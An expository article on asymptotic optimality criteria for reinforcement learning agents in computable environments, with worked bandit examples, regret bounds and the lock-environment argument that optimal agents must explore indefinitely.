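# Strong, weak and in-mean asymptotic optimality: which of them an agent can achieve in every computable environment

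## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Asymptotic optimality is a standard for agents that learn by trial and error in unknown environments. An agent meets it when, over time, the reward it can expect gets arbitrarily close to the best it could expect from its present position. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents whose only sign of success is a numerical reward, and in particular to its most general form, which assumes almost nothing about the environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined a strong and a weak version of the standard, and later work added a third based on the expected shortfall. Whether any agent can meet the standard depends on the version, on whether the agent may act at random, and on how far ahead it looks.

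### The interaction

An agent and an environment interact in numbered time steps. At step t the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t and a reward r_t, a number between 0 and 1. The interaction continues forever, and the environment is never reset. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Discrete time steps can describe the robot's interaction with a continuous world because its electronics run at discrete frequencies.

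The history h_t is the full record of actions, observations and rewards before step t. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns the next observation and reward, or probabilities for them.

This is much wider than the usual textbook setting. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action, so an algorithm can learn by returning to the same situation many times and trying different actions. General environments need not allow this. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that gives no observations and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current time step.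 The right answer is "composite" at step 91 (7 × 13) and "prime" at step 97. A learner that treats all steps as the same situation will find only that each word is sometimes rewarded. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the more everyday example of a chatbot's conversation with a person, during which the person never returns to the same state.

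Treating each history as a separate state makes any environment Markov, but this is of little use because no state then occurs twice.

General environments may also contain traps, situations from which the agent cannot recover the reward it could have had. Much of the theory rules these out by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other. Leike drops that assumption because a robot that drives off a cliff may not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

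The setting keeps one simplifying assumption, that the agent stands outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike accepts that this fits a chess program well but real machines less well, because the hardware they run on is part of the world they act on.

### Which environments count

The class of environments must be limited, and the literature limits it to computable ones. A deterministic environment, one that always returns the same observation and reward for the same history and action, is computable if a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer, with unlimited memory) can work out that observation and reward. The prime-or-composite environment is computable.

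In a stochastic environment the rule returns probabilities, which may have infinitely many digits, so the definition requires only that they can be approximated. Cohen and colleagues require two programs that compute a lower and an upper bound on each probability, with the two bounds within 1/n of each other for any chosen n. Deterministic environments are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1, so if no agent of some kind can succeed in all deterministic computable environments, none can succeed in all stochastic ones. However, an agent that succeeds in every deterministic computable environment may still fail in a stochastic one.

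Lattimore and Hutter argue that this class is the widest interesting one by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that can intuitively be computed. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "intuitively" has no formal definition. Applied to physics, it becomes the stronger claim that the universe itself is computable, possibly with the help of a source of random noise. If so, every environment an agent could actually meet is in the class. Leike adds some support from physics, noting that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information and pass through finitely many states in a given time.

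These arguments make the choice plausible without settling it. Lattimore and Hutter call the restriction to computable environments a philosophical one, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls these environments the most general only "in some arguable sense". The choice also has a technical reason, which may matter as much in practice. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can number the computable environments 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent can give each of them some positive weight in its beliefs. This is impossible for the class of all rules, which is too large to number.

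Asymptotic optimality is harder to achieve across such a wide class because "every computable environment" includes environments designed to defeat one particular agent. Several of the impossibility proofs construct such an environment.

### Policies

A policy specifies how the agent acts after every possible history. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history, while a randomising policy assigns probabilities to the actions. The definitions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* cover deterministic policies. Leike allows both kinds, as do Cohen and colleagues, and the answer to one of the main questions depends on whether randomising policies are allowed.

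A fixed policy can learn because its input is the whole history. For example, the policy "pull each of two levers fifty times, then stay with the one that has given more reward" never changes, yet an agent that follows it will end up on different levers in different environments.

A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each history, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Suppose the agent picks a lever by tossing a fair coin, and the left lever gives reward 1 with probability 2/3. Then the probability that the history begins with "left, reward 1" is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In this field's theorems, "with probability 1" refers to the distribution over histories that the agent's own policy produces in the true environment μ.

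### Value and the normaliser

The agent receives rewards forever, so their sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount function, a sequence of weights γ_1, γ_2, … on the rewards, with a finite sum. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give two purposes for discounting: to avoid infinite totals and to make the agent care more about present rewards than later ones. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where the weight of step t is γ^t for a fixed γ between 0 and 1.

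In this literature, each time step has a fixed discount weight. A reward at step 500 has weight γ_500 whether the agent evaluates it at step 1 or at step 499, so the agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed.

Let Γ_t be the total weight still to come, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …. The value of policy π in environment μ from history h_t on is

V_μ(π, h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + … | h_t ]

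where E stands for the expectation over what may happen if the agent follows π from there.

The value of a policy includes the normalising factor 1/Γ_t because without it every policy's value would shrink to zero as t grows. The shortfall of every policy would shrink too, so even the worst agent would count as asymptotically optimal. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, for example, the total weight remaining at step t is 0.9^t/0.1, which is about 0.00027 at step 100. An agent that received the maximum reward at every step from then on would collect a discounted total of only 0.00027, and an agent that received nothing would collect 0. By step 200 the difference is below one hundred-millionth. Cohen and colleagues remark that all asymptotic results would be trivial without the normaliser.

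With the normaliser, value is a weighted average of future rewards and lies between 0 and 1. An agent that will receive a reward of 0.7 at every step has value 0.7 at step 1 and at step one million. The normaliser doesn't change the ranking of policies at any given moment, because it multiplies all their values by the same factor. Under geometric discounting, the formula simplifies to (1 − γ) times the expectation of r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, the form Kim and Lee (2026) use in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

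### The gap

The gap at time t is the best achievable value from h_t minus the value of the agent's own policy there:

gap = max over all policies π′ of V_μ(π′, h_t) − V_μ(π, h_t)

The maximum is over all policies, including those that someone who knew μ would choose. It exists because the action and observation sets are finite and the weights have a finite sum.

A small example from Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper has two actions, 0 and 1. The reward equals the number of the action with probability 2/3 and the other number with probability 1/3. The best policy always takes action 1 and has value 2/3. A policy that always takes action 0 has value 1/3, so its gap is 1/3 at every step. An agent that is about to take action 0 once and then action 1 forever loses 1/3 in expected reward on one step. That step carries a share 1 − γ of the remaining discount weight, so the agent's gap is (1 − γ)/3,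 or about 0.033 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0033 for γ = 0.99. The gap therefore includes future losses, such as those from any exploring the agent will soon do.

The best achievable value is calculated from h_t, the history the agent itself has produced, so an agent can make an irreversible mistake and still count as optimal afterwards. Suppose that going left on the first step leads to reward 1 for ever and going right leads to reward 0 for ever. An agent that goes right has a gap of 1 before its first action and a gap of 0 at every later step, because no policy can do better from inside the trap. Lattimore and Hutter raise this problem with the example of an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell", and regard it as apparently unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

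Take two environments that differ only in whether a first move to the left or to the right leads into a trap. Before it acts, the agent has no evidence about which one it is in, so any policy, even a randomising one, has at least an even chance of entering the trap in one of them. No agent can therefore be guaranteed to approach the value that the best informed policy would have obtained from the start. The shortfall from that policy is called regret, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) bounds it only by assuming that the environment lets agents recover from their mistakes. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, because an agent can enter the trap and still meet it by making the best of its situation afterwards.

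### The effective horizon

An agent that discounts cares in principle about the whole infinite future, though nearly all the weight sits in a finite stretch of it. The effective horizon H_t(ε) measures that stretch. It is the smallest number of steps k for which the weight remaining after k more steps, Γ_{t+k}, is at most a fraction ε of Γ_t. For geometric discounting the ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is just γ^k, so H_t(ε) is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up:

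| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 7 steps | 22 steps | 44 steps |
| γ = 0.99 | 69 steps | 230 steps | 459 steps |

Under geometric discounting, the horizon is bounded and does not depend on the time t. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks about 230 steps ahead both at the start of its life and after a billion steps. Other discount functions make the agent more far-sighted with age. For instance, the weights e^(−√k)/√k give a horizon that grows in proportion to √t, and the weights 1/(k(k+1)) give one that grows in proportion to t. Lattimore and Hutter allow for such functions partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted as they age.

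The proofs use the horizon to reduce an infinite problem to a finite one. If two policies act identically for the next H_t(ε) steps, their values differ by at most ε, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the later steps carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight. With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that acts optimally for 22 steps has a value within 0.1 of the optimal value, however badly it acts later.

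*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* defines H_t(p) differently, as the smallest h for which the steps from t to t + h together hold more than a share p of the weight. For γ = 0.9, its H_t(1/4) is 2, because steps t, t + 1 and t + 2 hold 27% of the weight. In the convention used here, which is also that of Leike and of Cohen and colleagues, H_t(1/4) is 14. H_t(1 − ε) in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* corresponds to H_t(ε) here, with a difference of one step.

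### Beliefs about the environment

Many agents in this literature are Bayesian. They start with a prior that gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted average of the environments' predictions. After a history h, the posterior weight of ν is w(ν) times the probability that ν gave to the observations and rewards in h, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. Suppose the class contains only two environments, A and B, each with weight 1/2. In both, the right lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B, and otherwise gives 0. At the start, the mixture gives a reward of 1 from the left lever a probability of 1/2. After one such reward the posterior weight of A is 2/3, after two it is 4/5, and after three it is 8/9, at which point the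 mixture gives a fourth a probability of 8/9 × 2/3 + 1/9 × 1/3, or about 0.63. For the full class of computable environments, Cohen and colleagues use a prior in which an environment's weight falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that computes it, though their results require only that the true environment has positive weight. In a deterministic class, a single wrong prediction permanently reduces an environment's weight to zero. What the agent learns also depends on its actions. In the example, A and B predict the same reward from the right lever, so pulling it never changes the weights.

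## The three criteria and how they differ

The gap at time t, G_t, depends on the history so far. The history is random whenever the environment or the policy is random, so G_t is random too. A sequence of random quantities can go to zero in several senses, and each gives a different criterion. Three of these are the strong and weak criteria of Lattimore and Hutter and the in-mean criterion that Leike and colleagues use.

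### The definitions

A policy meets a criterion in a class of environments if the condition below holds in every environment μ in the class, on the histories the policy itself produces in μ.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| strong | G_t → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1 |
| weak | (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_n)/n → 0 as n → ∞, with probability 1 |
| in-mean | E[G_t] → 0 as t → ∞ |

If the same agent is run many times in the same environment, each run gives its own infinite sequence of gaps. The strong criterion requires the gaps to shrink to zero in every run, except for a set of runs with total probability 0. The weak criterion allows the same exception but requires only that the average of the gaps over time within each run shrink to zero. The in-mean criterion averages the gaps across runs at each time t, and requires that average to shrink to zero as t grows.

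The weak and in-mean criteria therefore allow different kinds of failure. Under the weak criterion, an agent may make serious mistakes infinitely often in every run, as long as the share of time it spends on them goes to zero. Under the in-mean criterion, it may also keep making serious mistakes, as long as the probability that it is making one at time t goes to zero as t grows.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that their weak criterion looks somewhat arbitrary. They could have allowed fewer serious errors, for example by requiring the number of errors to grow more slowly than log n instead of n. They chose the loosest version of this kind that made sense to them, but even that is too strict for some discount functions.

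None of the three criteria limits how long convergence can take. An agent may need a thousand steps to get its gap below 0.1 in one environment and 10^100 steps in another, and still meet any of the criteria in a class that contains both.

### Convergence in mean and in probability

There is a fourth natural condition, convergence in probability: for every ε > 0, the probability that G_t exceeds ε goes to zero. It needs no separate treatment here because it is equivalent to the in-mean criterion. Gaps lie between 0 and 1, so

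ε · P(G_t > ε) ≤ E[G_t] ≤ ε + P(G_t > ε)

The left inequality holds because runs with a gap above ε contribute at least ε each to the average. If the expected gap is 0.01, for example, the probability of a gap above 0.1 is at most 0.1. The right inequality holds because those runs contribute at most 1 each and the other runs contribute at most ε each. If the expected gap goes to zero, then by the left inequality P(G_t > ε) goes to zero for every ε. Conversely, if P(G_t > ε) goes to zero for every ε, then by the right inequality the expected gap is eventually below 2ε for every ε, so it also goes to zero.

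Because the gap never exceeds 1, it converges to zero in mean whenever it converges to zero in probability. This can fail without an upper bound. For example, a quantity that equals t with probability 1/t and is otherwise 0 goes to zero in probability, yet its mean is 1 at every t.

Leike compares the in-probability form to the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, under which an agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ after a stated number of steps. The in-mean criterion guarantees the same for every ε and δ but doesn't specify the number of steps. Leike holds that concrete rates are impossible in environments this general.

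### Which criterion implies which

The strong criterion implies the weak one. Suppose the gap stays below ε after some step T in a given run. The first T gaps are at most 1 each, so the average over n steps is at most T/n + ε, which is below 2ε once n is larger than T/ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the average is at most 0.02 by step 100,000.

The strong criterion also implies the in-mean one, even though the gap may settle near zero at very different times in different runs. Let A_t be the event that the gap exceeds ε at step t or later. These events shrink as t grows. A run in all of them has a gap above ε infinitely often, and under the strong criterion such runs have total probability zero. The probability of A_t therefore goes to zero. Since P(G_t > ε) is at most P(A_t), the gap goes to zero in probability, and so in mean.

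A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment has only one possible run, so the expected gap equals the gap, and the strong and in-mean criteria coincide. A deterministic policy that fails the strong criterion in such an environment therefore fails the in-mean criterion too.

The weak and in-mean criteria both imply a weaker condition, that the expected gap, averaged over time, goes to zero. For an in-mean policy, this follows from applying the T/n + ε argument above to the expected gaps. For a weak policy, the time-averaged gap is a random quantity between 0 and 1 that goes to zero with probability 1, so its expectation also goes to zero. Neither the weak nor the in-mean criterion implies the other, and an agent can meet both without meeting the strong one.

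### Four policies for a two-armed bandit

Very simple environments are enough to show this. A bandit is an environment in which the reward depends only on which of several levers, or arms, the agent has just pulled. Take two arms, a good one that always gives reward 1 and a bad one that always gives reward 0, and let the class contain only this bandit. The best achievable value is 1 after any history. The gap is therefore the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls on future pulls of the bad arm. Under geometric discounting,

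G_t = (1 − γ) · E[ b_t + γ b_{t+1} + γ² b_{t+2} + … | h_t ]

where b_s is 1 if the agent pulls the bad arm at step s and 0 otherwise. All four policies below are deliberately foolish, since an agent that knew its class had only this one member would never touch the bad arm. They serve to separate the definitions. With γ = 0.9 the results are as follows.

| When the policy pulls the bad arm | Strong | Weak | In-mean |
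|---|---|---|---|
| at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | fails | holds | fails |
| for all of the block from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, with probability 1/k | fails | fails | holds |
| in pairs, starting a pair at step t with probability 1/t | fails | holds | holds |
| singly, at step t with probability 1/t | holds | holds | holds |

The first policy, from Leike and colleagues, pulls the bad arm at every step that is a power of two. Just before each bad pull, the next step carries a share 1 − γ = 0.1 of the remaining weight, so the gap is at least 0.1. This recurs forever and involves no randomness, so the policy fails both the strong and in-mean criteria. The average gap still goes to zero. A bad pull at step s adds (1 − γ)γ^(s−t) to the gap at each step t ≤ s, and these contributions sum to less than 1. By step 1,024 the agent has made 11 bad pulls, the gaps add up to about 8, and the average is about 0.008.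 By step 1,048,576 it has made 21 bad pulls and the average is about 0.00002.

The failure depends on both the discount function and the policy. With the weights e^(−√k)/√k, whose horizon grows in proportion to √t, step t has about 1/(2√t) of the remaining weight. The same bad pull then lowers the value by about 0.016 at step 1,024 and 0.0005 at step 1,048,576, and the same policy meets all three criteria.

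For the other direction, Leike and colleagues point out that convergence in probability does not guarantee that time averages converge with probability 1. The second policy is an example. It divides time into blocks that double in length, with block k running from step 2^k to step 2^(k+1) − 1. At the first step of block k the agent picks the bad arm with probability 1/k, independently of earlier blocks. It then repeats that choice, which is recorded in its history, until the block ends. The in-mean criterion holds because, from block k onwards, the probability of a bad pull at any given step is at most 1/k. The expected gap is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it is also at most 1/k. It goes to zero slowly, and the bound is still 0.05 at step 1,048,576, where block 20 begins.

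The weak criterion fails because infinitely many blocks go bad. The probability that none of the blocks from K to N is bad is

(1 − 1/K) · (1 − 1/(K+1)) · … · (1 − 1/N) = (K − 1)/N

since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. For any fixed K this goes to zero as N grows, so with probability 1 there is always another bad block to come. Inside a bad block the gap is above 0.99 as long as at least 44 steps of the block remain, because the agent is committed to the bad arm for longer than it effectively looks ahead. Block k also contains more than half of all the steps taken up to its end. Each time a long bad block ends, then, the average gap over the agent's whole life is about 1/2 or more. Every good block that follows roughly halves the average, until the next bad block pushes it up again. The average never settles at zero, in almost any run.

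The first policy is certain to make mistakes, but they are brief. The second makes very long mistakes, but these become so rare that at any fixed late time the agent is probably not making one.

The third policy starts a pair of bad pulls at step t with probability 1/t, unless it is already in the middle of a pair. By the same cancelling product, it starts infinitely many pairs. After the first pull of a pair, the agent must make the second, so its gap at that point is at least 0.1 and the strong criterion fails. The in-mean criterion holds because the probability of a bad pull at step t is at most 1/t + 1/(t − 1), which goes to zero. The weak criterion holds because the number of pairs started by step n grows only about as fast as log n, and the gap outside the pairs is at most 2/t.

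If the agent makes single pulls instead of pairs, independently with probability 1/t at each step t, all three criteria hold. The gap is then the same after every history. It is a weighted average of 1/t, 1/(t+1), 1/(t+2), ..., so it is at most 1/t. The agent still never stops making bad pulls. The chance that it makes none from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 is 999/1,000,000, or about one in a thousand, and the expected number in the first million steps is about 14.

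This last case follows directly from the definition. The gap at time t compares the values of two policies before the agent has chosen its action, so a small chance of a mistake adds little to the gap, even in runs where the mistake then happens. In the third policy, the first bad pull commits the agent to another, so from then on the second mistake is certain. Lattimore and Hutter, who define a policy as a deterministic rule, wrote that the key difference between their two criteria is that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, whereas a weakly optimal one may explore for ever with decreasing frequency. This does not hold for policies that randomise. An agent that can toss a fresh coin at every step can keep trying the inferior arm for ever and still meet the strong criterion, and one of the agents described later relies on this.

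### The self-optimising property

All three criteria concern histories that the agent itself has produced. Self-optimisation, an older property, drops this restriction. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter studied policies whose value converges to the optimal value however the past actions came about. Under Lattimore and Hutter's later definition, a policy is self-optimising if its gap goes to zero along every infinite history, in every environment of the class.

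Self-optimisation is much more demanding. An agent that must do well only on its own histories can make sure it has learned what it needs, but a self-optimising policy must also do well when it takes over after another agent has acted for a million steps without learning anything.

Suppose a class contains two bandits, A and B. The right arm always gives reward 1/2 in both, while the left arm always gives 1 in A and 0 in B. A policy that pulls left once and then stays with the better arm has a gap of zero from step 2 onwards in both bandits, so it meets the strong criterion. But a history in which the agent has pulled only the right arm fits both bandits equally well, however long it is. If the policy next pulls left with probability p, it loses 1/2 on that step with probability p in B and with probability 1 − p in A. With γ = 0.9, the gap is therefore at least 0.05p in B and at least 0.05(1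 − p) in A, so it is at least 0.025 in one of the two. This holds at every step of the history, so no policy is self-optimising in this class under geometric discounting.

If the horizon grows without limit, one test pull takes up a smaller and smaller share of the remaining weight, and the policy "if the history does not show which bandit this is, pull left once" is self-optimising. More generally, Hutter proved that ergodic Markov decision processes, meaning here those in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, admit self-optimising policies if the ratio γ_{k+1}/γ_k of successive discount weights goes to 1, which makes the horizon grow. The weights 1/k² meet this condition, but geometric discounting does not.

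Hutter's policies ignore everything that happened before the present step. From there they act at random for a while, estimate the transition probabilities from what happens, and then follow the best policy for the estimate. The random phase gets longer with time, which improves the estimate, but its share of the horizon shrinks to zero. Hutter also gave an undiscounted version for an agent with a fixed lifespan of m steps. It acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, which takes up a share m^(−1/3) of its life. The error of the estimate is also of the order m^(−1/3), so the average reward per step falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times m^(−1/3).

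His main theorem is that the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises value in the Bayesian mixture ξ, is self-optimising for a class of environments whenever any policy is. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest posterior-weighted average value of all policies, and so the lowest posterior-weighted average gap from the optimal value. Its gap in the true environment μ, multiplied by the posterior weight of μ, is therefore at most the weighted average gap of any self-optimising policy, which goes to zero. With probability 1 the posterior weight of μ does not go to zero, so the gap in μ must go to zero.

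Leike calls this theorem a source of great confusion because the original statement is not very explicit about how the histories arise. In his version, one fixed policy generates the histories in the true environment, and both the assumption and the conclusion concern those histories. A Bayes-optimal agent will therefore act well if it takes over after enough exploration, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will explore enough on its own, and in the class of all computable environments it does not. Lattimore and Hutter similarly observe that their own weakly optimal agent would lose its guarantee on histories chosen by someone else, even with the gap averaged over time.

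### Regret and recoverability

Regret, the shortfall from the best informed policy, differs from the gap in that it counts rewards from the first step and without discounting:

R_m = max over all policies π′ of E[r_1 + … + r_m under π′] − E[r_1 + … + r_m under π]

The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that R_m/m, the average reward the agent loses per step over a life of m steps, goes to zero as m grows.

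Traps would make this impossible to guarantee, so Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. Let V*(h_t) be the best achievable value after history h_t. In a recoverable environment, the difference in expected V*(h_t) between t − 1 steps of optimal behaviour and t − 1 steps of any other behaviour goes to zero as t grows, even for the worst alternative. If an agent acts badly and then switches to the best policy, the expected loss from its past behaviour therefore approaches zero as the switch comes later.

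The two-armed bandit is recoverable because its best achievable value is always 1. Now suppose an agent starts in a room that gives reward 1/2 at every step. A second room gives reward 1 at every step, but walking there takes 10 steps with no reward. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, walking has value 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and staying has value 0.5. The best policy is to stay forever, and an agent that does so has a gap of zero at every step. But by step 1,000 it has collected a total reward of 500, whereas an agent that walked at once has 990, and the staying agent's regret keeps growing by 1/2 per step. The environment is not recoverable under this discounting because the best achievable value is always 1 in the second room and 0.5 in the first.

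With the weights e^(−√k)/√k, the value of walking is about 0.61 at step 100, 0.95 at step 10,000 and 0.995 at step 1,000,000. The difference between the rooms disappears, so the environment becomes recoverable. Leike and colleagues note that if the horizon grows without limit, every environment with finitely many states is recoverable as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other, ignoring states that it is bound to leave for good. This holds even if the agent can't see the states. Under geometric discounting, such environments are generally not recoverable, because the agent would need ever faster ways back.

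They prove that every policy that meets the in-mean criterion has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and the effective horizon H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t.

The conditions on the weights rule out time steps that the agent has little reason to care about. If the even steps had weight zero, an agent could pull the bad arm of the bandit at every even step and still have a gap of zero, with a regret of m/2. Weights that swing between high and very low values allow nearly the same thing. Geometric discounting and the weights e^(−√k)/√k satisfy all three conditions. The weights 1/(k(k+1)) do not, because their horizon grows in proportion to t.

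The proof turns a bound on discounted future rewards into a bound on undiscounted sums. Fix m and let d_t be the expected reward at step t of the policy that is best for the first m steps, minus the agent's. By recoverability, the best achievable value from step t is nearly the same after following either policy. By the in-mean criterion, the agent's value is close to the best achievable after its history. The other policy's value is at most the best achievable after its own history. So from some step t_0 on, the discounted and normalised sum of d_t, d_{t+1}, d_{t+2}, … is below ε. The same t_0 works for every m because recoverability holds even for the worst choice of policy.

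It remains to bound the undiscounted sum of the d_t. Leike and colleagues take the discounted sums that start at t_0, t_0 + 1, and so on up to m, and add them with multipliers chosen so that each d_t ends up with a total weight of exactly 1. Under geometric discounting the multipliers are 1/(1 − γ) for the first sum and 1 for each of the others. In general they are nonnegative because the weights never increase. After an allowance for the rewards beyond step m, the result is

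R_m ≤ t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · H_m(ε)

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the third term is about 45 for every m. After dividing by m, the first and third terms vanish as m grows, the third because the horizon grows more slowly than m. This leaves ε, which can be made as small as one likes. If the horizon were proportional to m, the third term would not vanish and the bound would be useless.

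The converse of the theorem is false. The bandit is recoverable, and the policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 11 by step 1,024 and 21 by step 1,048,576. It still fails the in-mean criterion, because its gap returns to at least 0.1 at every power of two. Leike adds that this example does not rule out the weak criterion, which the policy meets. The policy with the doubling blocks fails the weak criterion, although its regret is also sublinear. By the end of block 20, about 2.1 million steps, its expected number of bad pulls is about 111,000, or 5% of the total, and the percentage goes to zero as the blocks continue. Sublinear regret therefore guarantees neither the in-mean nor the weak criterion, even in a bandit.

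## Why the agent can never stop exploring

An agent that meets any of the three criteria in every computable environment has to keep exploring forever, even in an environment where exploring never increases its reward. The proof needs only two environments, which Lattimore and Hutter built to show that no deterministic agent meets the strong criterion. The agent can tell them apart only by playing, several times in a row, an action that has never given it any reward.

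### The lock environment

The first environment, μ, has two actions and no observations. "Up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives reward 0. The best policy always plays "up" and has value 1/2.

The second is the lock environment ν, which is identical to μ before some time T. From T on, "up" still gives reward 1/2, and "down" still gives 0 until the agent completes a full burst. A full burst is an unbroken series of "downs", begun at T or later, that is just long enough to cover more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining at its start. The last "down" of the burst gives reward 1, as does every later "down".

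Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, a full burst lasts three steps, which carry 27% of the total discount weight. Starting from any step at or after T, playing "down" forever gives rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, for a normalised value of 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.5 for playing "up" forever.

| γ | Full burst | Value of "down" for ever in ν | Value of "up" for ever in ν |
|---|---|---|---|
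| 0.9 | 3 steps | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 29 steps | 0.755 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 288 steps | 0.750 | 0.5 |

For any discount function, all but the last step of a full burst together hold at most a quarter of the weight, because otherwise a shorter burst would have been enough. The rewards of 1 therefore fall on at least three quarters of the weight, so the best achievable value in ν is at least 3/4 at every step from T on.

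Suppose a deterministic agent plays only finitely many full bursts in μ, and let T be a time after the last one ends. The environment ν behaves exactly like μ until the agent completes a full burst after T. The agent never completes such a burst in μ, so in ν it sees the same history, takes the same actions and never completes one there either. It collects at most 1/2 per step forever while at least 3/4 is available, so its gap is at least 1/4 at every step from T on.

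If the gap never falls below 1/4, the agent fails the strong criterion. It also fails the weak criterion, because the time average of the gap can't go to zero. It fails the in-mean criterion too, since that is equivalent to the strong one when neither the agent nor the environment is random. An agent that meets any of the three must therefore play infinitely many full bursts in μ.

The policy "always play up" has a gap of zero in μ at every step. It fails only because it would also play up in ν, where a better option exists, and the criteria apply to both environments.

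The argument also works if nobody knows when the agent stops exploring, because the class contains a lock environment for every T. Each is computable, since T is a constant in its program and the burst lengths are computable whenever the discount weights are. For example, an agent that stops exploring at step one billion fails in the environment whose lock opens one step later.

Lattimore and Hutter use the pair in the other direction. They start with an agent that meets the strong criterion, infer that it can make only finitely many full bursts in μ, and then use ν to show that it fails.

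### Agents that randomise

Lattimore and Hutter's proof covers deterministic policies. The extension to randomising policies below comes directly from the definitions rather than from their paper.

Suppose a randomising agent in μ has positive probability of playing only finitely many full bursts. The last burst may come at different times on different runs, so let S_T be the event that no full burst begins at or after time T. These events grow with T and together cover every run with finitely many full bursts, so some S_T has positive probability p. Fix such a T and put the agent in the lock environment with that T.

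As long as the agent has not completed a full burst since T, μ and ν return the same rewards, so the agent's histories have the same probabilities in both. The event S_T therefore has probability p in ν too.

One complication remains, because the gap depends on what the agent may still do. On a run in S_T the agent never opens the lock, but at time t it might have had a good chance of opening it soon, and that chance counts towards its value. Let q_t be the probability, given the history up to t, that the agent will ever complete a full burst from T on. If it does not, its rewards are at most 1/2, and if it does, they are at most 1. Before the lock has opened, its value is therefore at most 1/2 + q_t/2, and

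G_t ≥ 3/4 − (1/2 + q_t/2) = 1/4 − q_t/2

By Lévy's zero-one law, the probability of an event given an ever longer history tends, on almost every run, to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it does not. No later burst happens on the runs in S_T, so on almost all of them q_t tends to 0 and the gap eventually stays above any number below 1/4.

All three criteria then fail in ν. With probability p the agent gives up for good, in which case neither the gap nor its time average goes to zero. The expected gap stays at about p/4 or more in the long run. An agent that meets any of the criteria must therefore play infinitely many full bursts in μ with probability 1.

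### Why single exploratory steps are not enough

The fourth policy for the two-armed bandit, which pulled the bad arm at step t with probability 1/t, met all three criteria in a class containing only that bandit. It explores for ever, but it fails in the lock environment. With γ = 0.9, the chance that it plays "down" at steps t, t + 1 and t + 2 is 1/(t(t+1)(t+2)), which sums to about one in two million over all t from 1,000 on. If T = 1,000, the agent will keep trying "down" occasionally but will almost certainly never learn that three in a row would have opened the lock.

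An agent that decides each step by an independent coin toss makes infinitely many bursts of three "down" moves only if the probability of "down" falls no faster than about t^(−1/3), which is 1% at step one million. With γ = 0.99, a full burst is 29 steps, so the probability can fall no faster than about t^(−1/29), which is still 62% at step one million. An agent that plays "down" 62% of the time makes little use of what it has learned. The successful agents in this literature therefore decide to explore for a whole burst at once, or keep the probability of continuing high once a burst has begun.

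With γ = 0.9, a longer lock that opens on the seventh "down" is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53, still more than 0.5, so the agent must also play infinitely many bursts of seven. A lock that opens on the eighth is worth only 0.48, so even an agent that knew about it should not try to open it. With γ = 0.99, the longest lock worth opening takes 69 steps.

When the ordinary reward is lower, longer locks are worth opening. Leike gives an example in which the ordinary reward is ε/2 and the path to reward 1 is as long as the whole effective horizon H_t(ε). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the path is 22 steps long. Getting zero reward for 22 steps and then reward 1 at every later step is worth 0.098, about twice the ordinary 0.05. Leike concludes that an agent must explore for an entire effective horizon, infinitely often. If the horizon grows with the agent's age, the bursts of exploration must grow too. With the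 discount weights e^(−√k)/√k, a full burst in the original lock environment takes about 58 steps at step 10,000 and about 575 at step one million.

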